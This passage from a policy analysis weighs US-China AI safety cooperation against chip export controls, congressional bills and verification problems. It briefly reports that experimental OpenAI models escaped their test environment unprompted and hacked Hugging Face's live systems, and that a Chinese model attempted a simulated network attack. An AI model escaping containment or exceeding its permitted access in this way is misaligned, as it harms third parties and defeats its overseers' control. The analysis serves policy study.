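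At the Geneva talks, about two months after the FDD article appeared, the Chinese delegation did want export controls lifted, which supports the article's prediction about what Beijing would ask for. The Westinghouse comparison is weaker, because a company that builds reactors with a foreign partner has to share much of its technology, while officials can discuss AI incidents without giving anyone a model. The article treats AI safety as one more field in which Beijing would exploit cooperation, so it doesn't address whether an exchange could be too narrow to exploit.

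Singer agrees with the FDD fellows about chips but disagrees about talks. Singer opposes trading chips for cooperation on safety and dismisses a grand bargain to end the AI competition, but believes China now takes extreme risks seriously for its own reasons. If so, Washington shouldn't have to offer chips to get China to participate.

There is no public evidence that the two governments have traded chip access for safety commitments, or that either has formally offered to. Singer's remark that such a deal "was rejected in 2024" suggests that the idea came up, and Xi reportedly wanted looser chip controls when safety was on the agenda in September 2026. But asking for looser controls is different from offering to exchange specific safety commitments for specific chips. The Commerce Department's decision to tighten chip access three days before the Shenzhen summit also makes a quiet bargain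 there less likely.

### How Congress has tried to keep chips from China

In 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to limit China's total AI compute to 10% of the American total. According to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, he also proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best ones Chinese factories could make at scale.

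The limit caps China's total stock of compute at 10% of the American total. If the United States had 100 units, China could have 10. If Chinese factories and earlier imports already supplied seven, American companies could sell China another three. The limit would rise with the American total, so if that doubled to 200, China could have 20. Once Chinese factories could supply the full amount, permitted sales would fall to zero and American chip controls could no longer hold China to the limit.

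A tenfold national lead also wouldn't guarantee each American company a tenfold lead. Suppose five American companies each had 20 units of compute, and China put all 10 of its units into one project. That project would have half the compute of each American company, which would still be a serious handicap, but a much smaller one than a tenfold gap.

Moolenaar's plan accepts some sales because they would keep China dependent on American hardware and software. By December 2026, Congress was close to passing stricter rules through the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three measures under consideration.

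| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department set tracking rules for exported advanced AI chips, based on either their location or inventory checks |
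| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, with 150 days for partner countries to align their rules |

None of the three measures was law as of 4 December. Banks had got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing condemned the plan to add all three measures to the defense bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures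 needed to join the package.

The bills' recent momentum came largely from allegations of spying and smuggling. In November, The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) quoted lawmakers and advocates who thought the bills had become more likely to pass because of news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Scott then ordered Nvidia to preserve its records on alleged diversions of chips to China, as Williams and Cirrone (2026) reported in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. A vote for these bills is therefore poor evidence that a senator opposes safety talks.

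The AI OVERWATCH Act would make it much harder to trade chips for safety cooperation. It would bar the administration from offering Beijing Blackwell chips for at least 18 months and give Congress a chance to stop sales of less powerful ones. Members who fear such a trade could then worry less about the dialogue itself. The Act would also test Singer's belief that China has its own reasons to take part, since Beijing might lose interest in talks that couldn't bring it chips.

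In 2025 Trump also loosened chip controls without any safety agreement, through a deal that allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. Administration officials and Nvidia argued that it was better for Chinese customers to rely on American technology than on Huawei's. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* reports that Republican critics of China mostly avoided challenging Trump over the deal, although Moolenaar publicly opposed it. Nvidia then lobbied successfully, with White House support, to have a bill giving American buyers first claim on its chips removed from that year's defense package.

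Commercial pressure has therefore done more visible damage to the controls than safety diplomacy has. Critics still have reason to be suspicious, because an administration that treats chip access as negotiable in trade talks might do the same in safety talks.

### A proposed ban on joint research

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much broader separation on 29 January 2025. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would bar Americans from intentionally conducting AI research in China or with a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body, and from transferring information about AI research to or from those institutions. Individuals could face fines of up to $1 million and companies up to $100 million, and violators could also lose federal grants and contracts.

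The research ban has no exception for safety. An American professor who worked with a Chinese university on preventing models from helping with biological weapons could break the law, even if they planned to publish everything. The bill's definition of a Chinese "entity of concern" includes the government, so the bill could also obstruct an official exchange of test methods, depending on how courts applied it to American officials.

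Senator Hawley said in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, published by his office, that American money and data were strengthening a rival. His bill comes closer to forbidding safety cooperation than any of the chip measures, but that is because the bill is broad, and preventing such cooperation isn't part of his published case for it. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could hurt American technical dominance.

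The bill has made no visible progress since Hawley introduced it. The latest action listed on the tracking site wtfvote.us is its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee that same day. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Beijing's own restrictions

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. An exchange limited to published test methods might avoid these controls, but sharing unpublished techniques could require permission from both the Chinese and US governments.

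Chinese companies have also become more guarded. In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, sent a delegation to China on its first such visit in seven years. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that the country's biggest technology companies declined to meet the delegation. The visit coincided with an American accusation that Moonshot had improperly used Anthropic's models. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, said the lack of meetings was "itself a data point".

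The companies had little to gain from helping a commission write a report for Congress, so their refusals don't show that they would stay away from talks arranged by both governments. Singer wants American developers closely involved in any discussion of testing because they know their own models best. The Chinese side would need similar help, but some of the companies best placed to give it may be reluctant to take part.

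## Is some cooperation necessary, and could it work without trust?

Supporters of cooperation rarely claim that Beijing is trustworthy. They argue that the United States has to deal with China on AI safety anyway, and their argument has three premises:

1. A model built in either country can cause harm in both.
2. Chinese models are close enough to American ones in ability for this to matter.
3. The United States can't remove the risk by acting alone.

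Evidence from 2026 supports the first two fairly well, at least for hacking. The third is true as worded, but it doesn't prove as much as supporters need it to.

### Testing the premises

In July 2026, without being told to, several experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than two million AI models. *Who's watching the machines?* (Yang, 2026), an article in the state-run Beijing Review, reports OpenAI's explanation that the models had become "hyperfocused" on solving an internal test. There is no public sign that the attack did any damage in China, but it did not depend on which country the servers were in.

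A Chinese model could cause similar trouble for Americans, though probably only against weaker targets. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once given a way in. There is no comparable incident involving biological weapons, and the premise there rests on the fact that infectious diseases cross borders.

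The second premise depends on how one measures the gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Chinese models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag for open models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

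A model that lags by only a few months can still be much less capable. On ExploitBench, a public test, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is the ability to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models achieved it on 20 of the flaws on average.

The lag is also the time defenders have to prepare. If a downloadable Chinese model can do something dangerous six months after a closed American model can, defenders have six months. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

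As for the third premise, Washington can restrict American models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Such an order doesn't affect a model that a Chinese company gives away. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

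An American slowdown has the same weakness. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Export controls slow Chinese developers directly. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) agree that the controls have slowed China but argue that they only postpone powerful Chinese AI. One reason they give is that ten times as much compute improves performance by much less than ten times, so an American lead in chips can't keep China behind forever.

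A critic can accept all this and still believe that tighter controls would reduce the risk more than a Chinese promise would. The premises also show only that somebody in China has to act on safety, and Chinese regulators and companies might do that without an agreement with Washington. Whether cooperation is necessary therefore depends on whether it would get them to act sooner or more competently than they would on their own.

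### What Democrats in Congress have asked for

On 18 September 2026, a week before the Washington summit, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the group. They asked for four things, which House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists:

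- shared safety standards and red lines
- a permanent crisis channel, which each side would also use to report unusual events
- action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- dialogue between American and Chinese researchers on safety

The members wanted the talks to address "the dangers that neither country can manage alone". Of their requests, the crisis channel has made the most visible progress. The letter may have had little to do with that, since American officials proposed the incident channel only two days after the letter. Beijing would probably find the request on third parties the hardest to accept in full, because Chinese companies publish the weights of almost all their models.

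Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators went further on 23 September, urging Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use advanced models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* lists their main subjects as standards for development and testing, oversight of models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of any agreement.

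The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). This is the most ambitious proposal in either letter and the one that most needs verification, because a country that secretly kept training would gain the time the other gave up. The senators admitted that they didn't know how consistently China applied its existing testing rules. As a precedent, they cited nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included ways to check compliance.

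Neither group's published requests included looser chip controls, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was pressing Trump at the time to tighten them. No Republican signed either letter, but a Republican administration was arranging safety talks, so they aren't only a Democratic cause.

James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, made a simpler case two days after the November midterm elections. He said China's leaders don't want "rogue AI agents" breaking into their computer systems and water utilities any more than Americans do. Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) reported the remark in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, and the headline of the Defense One version describes him as calling for a "permanent, serious" dialogue. Walkinshaw's argument relies on Chinese self-interest, so it doesn't require trust, but a government could fear rogue agents less than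 it fears falling behind the United States.

### Talking in order to learn

Some former officials would talk to Beijing even if it never agreed to anything. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". Chu argued in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that Americans learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded and failed. Without them, she said, the United States would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

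This argument should appeal to hawks, because it holds even if the Chinese side is insincere. But an American who publicly recommends talks as a way to find weaknesses confirms Chinese suspicions about intelligence gathering and gives Chinese delegates a good reason to say less. Those delegates would also learn from the talks.

Some officials whose work requires them to be wary of Beijing also support narrow cooperation. In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for working with China on AI crisis hotlines and urged companies to allow independent safety tests before release, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026).

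### Would Beijing keep its word?

The most serious objection is that China won't make or keep any commitment that matters. Chris McGuire argued this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

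McGuire accepts that China and the United States both want to keep terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, and that this will require cooperation in the long term. But he doubts that Beijing is ready to cooperate. He thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists misusing a model, so they treat safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls.

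McGuire also points to China's record on arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests only nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Chinese leaders have never had a scare like that. McGuire thinks the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is probably a special case, since he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

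He proposes combining talks limited to safety with "maximum pressure". The United States would close the gaps in its export controls and try to extend its lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. If China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it might then want limits on both countries, and it would expect Washington to catch it if it cheated.

The plan protects export controls and gives Beijing no reward for empty promises. It does little about the danger in the meantime, when Chinese companies would still be publishing models that anyone could misuse. It might even increase that danger. Brundage and Werner warn that if Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to the Party's survival, they might cut corners on safety or take more extreme steps. McGuire describes any agreement today as "impossible to verify", yet expects superior American models to detect violations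 later. If he is right, verification depends partly on capability, but he doesn't explain how those models would detect violations.

Since McGuire wrote, AFP has reported that the hacking ability of the best models was leading Beijing to reconsider the dangers of AI (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, also reached since then, goes beyond nuclear weapons but is too vague to refute McGuire.

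### Nothing as countable as a battleship

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about what Washington might sign. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, whose full title ends with "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", bases its case on two treaties that went wrong.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage. The major naval powers designed their fleets around the limits for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits. This left the other navies with fleets planned for restrictions their rival no longer accepted. The Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

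The R Street Institute thinks an AI treaty could fail because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". Inspectors could measure a battleship, but they would learn little about what an AI model can do by counting its parameters, the numbers inside it. A research program that obeys a treaty may also look exactly like one that breaks it.

The naval example is a little awkward for this argument. Battleships were among the easiest weapons to count, but the treaty still collapsed because Japan could leave. Counting weapons protects a country from secret cheating but not from open withdrawal. The biological weapons example is closer to AI, where the evidence of a violation might be a file on a server.

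Compute is probably the closest thing AI has to tonnage. Brundage and Werner expect that the two countries would verify commitments by tracking compute use, since large training runs need many chips. Tracking might reveal a huge secret training run, but it would miss smuggled chips, distillation and unusually efficient training, and it couldn't show that a smaller model was harmless.

R Street's objection is strong against binding red lines and the senators' mutual pause. It doesn't apply to a hotline or voluntary norms, which R Street supports because neither would restrict American companies. But China would also be free to ignore voluntary norms, so R Street avoids the harm of a broken treaty by giving up enforceable limits.

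### Two designs that don't rely on trust

In July 2026, researchers at two Washington think tanks proposed forms of cooperation that would be useful even if neither government believed the other. Sheehan (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, proposed a technical exchange that borrows Sheehan's idea of parallel action.

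| | Safety in parallel (Carnegie) | Technical exchange (Brookings) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help each country make its own AI safer and see what the other is doing | Reach a common understanding of a few risks and how to reduce them |
| Subjects | New threats, tests for dangerous abilities, experience with regulation | Hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; failures that could damage critical infrastructure |
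| Participants | Officials, with unofficial dialogues for less sensitive subjects | Senior officials together with government technical experts |
| Off the table | Bargaining over chip controls | Chip controls, Chinese access to American models, pressure on China to restrict open models |
| Binding agreements | A bonus if they come | Not a goal |

Under Sheehan's plan, each government would act on safety because it thought its own security required it, whatever the other did. American and Chinese experts would meet to compare methods. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a danger, the Americans wouldn't have to believe them. They could ask detailed questions, and the answers would often show whether the Chinese had done serious work on the problem.

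Sheehan's parallel action answers McGuire's objection about broken promises because it doesn't depend on promises. It also rules out trading chips for safety, since Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials came only to bargain over chips. But it doesn't provide verification. A Chinese official might understand a danger and do nothing about it, and Sheehan concedes that parallel action may "prove insufficient" as the technology develops.

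Sheehan deals with leakage by weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because experts have no agreed unit for either quantity and may misjudge a technique before it is widely used. When the balance is too uncertain, Sheehan would discuss broad approaches to testing instead.

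The Brookings design covers a narrower range of subjects and excludes more. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want a negotiation at all, which answers R Street's fear that talks will drift into binding limits. Their list of dangers is technical and leaves no obvious place for Chinese content control. They also want each delegation to combine political authority with expertise, to avoid repeating the mismatch at Geneva.

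The proposed model for any later understanding is the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Both presidents already wanted this, so the negotiators only had to agree on when and how to say so. This is a realistic way to get a joint statement, but it works only for limits both governments would have chosen anyway.

The Brookings proposal is weakest on open models. Experts could discuss how to make them more secure, but American officials wouldn't press China to stop releasing them. MacCarthy and Schonander have good reasons for this limit, since Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and Washington encourages open models at home. But downloadable models are the best evidence that the United States can't remove the risk alone, so the exchange might leave Chinese developers to handle the problem that best justifies it. Sharing red-teaming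 and other safety techniques also carries some risk of leakage.

### A limit that no treaty required

Chinese developers sometimes limit dangerous abilities for their own reasons. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from two stages of the model's training while keeping ordinary coding tasks. The company didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a repost on ChinaTechNews.

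Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes. The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to take control of the software in three attempts or fewer. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for Moonshot's earlier model and a rival as well.

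| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 had three months earlier. Moonshot's principle is to stay behind the best closed models, so the hacking ability it is willing to release will rise as those models improve. Outsiders can't compare the model before and after the cuts without the version Moonshot held back.

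Moonshot was also under pressure. In July, the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. China's draft export controls, published a week before the announcement, would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. But no agreement with Washington required the cuts. The case supports Sheehan's assumption that Chinese developers and officials have their own reasons to act, but it also shows that voluntary limits can be modest.

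### What a Chinese expert would put on the agenda

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave a Chinese view of the talks in September 2026. Xiao (2026) acknowledges in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left Washington to shape most of the proposals.

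Xiao would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, especially hacking and biological weapons. The two governments could identify kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The second group of topics covers models that malfunction, and a joint working group would compare testing methods and incident reporting. The third group, which Xiao thinks may be the least politically sensitive, covers wider social effects such as harm to children and lost jobs.

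Much of this overlaps with the House Democrats' requests. Xiao also wants each government to name emergency contacts, because officials could mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. To show why communication matters, Xiao cites the Hugging Face incident, in which an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's runaway agent.

Two of the suggestions would worry American critics. Xiao proposes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation, which would be hard to discuss without raising China's content controls. Xiao also suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This asks for much less than trading chips for safety cooperation, but it would still give Beijing some influence over the timing of export controls, and it conflicts with McGuire's call for maximum pressure. Washington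 took such measures just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still discussed AI with Trump there.
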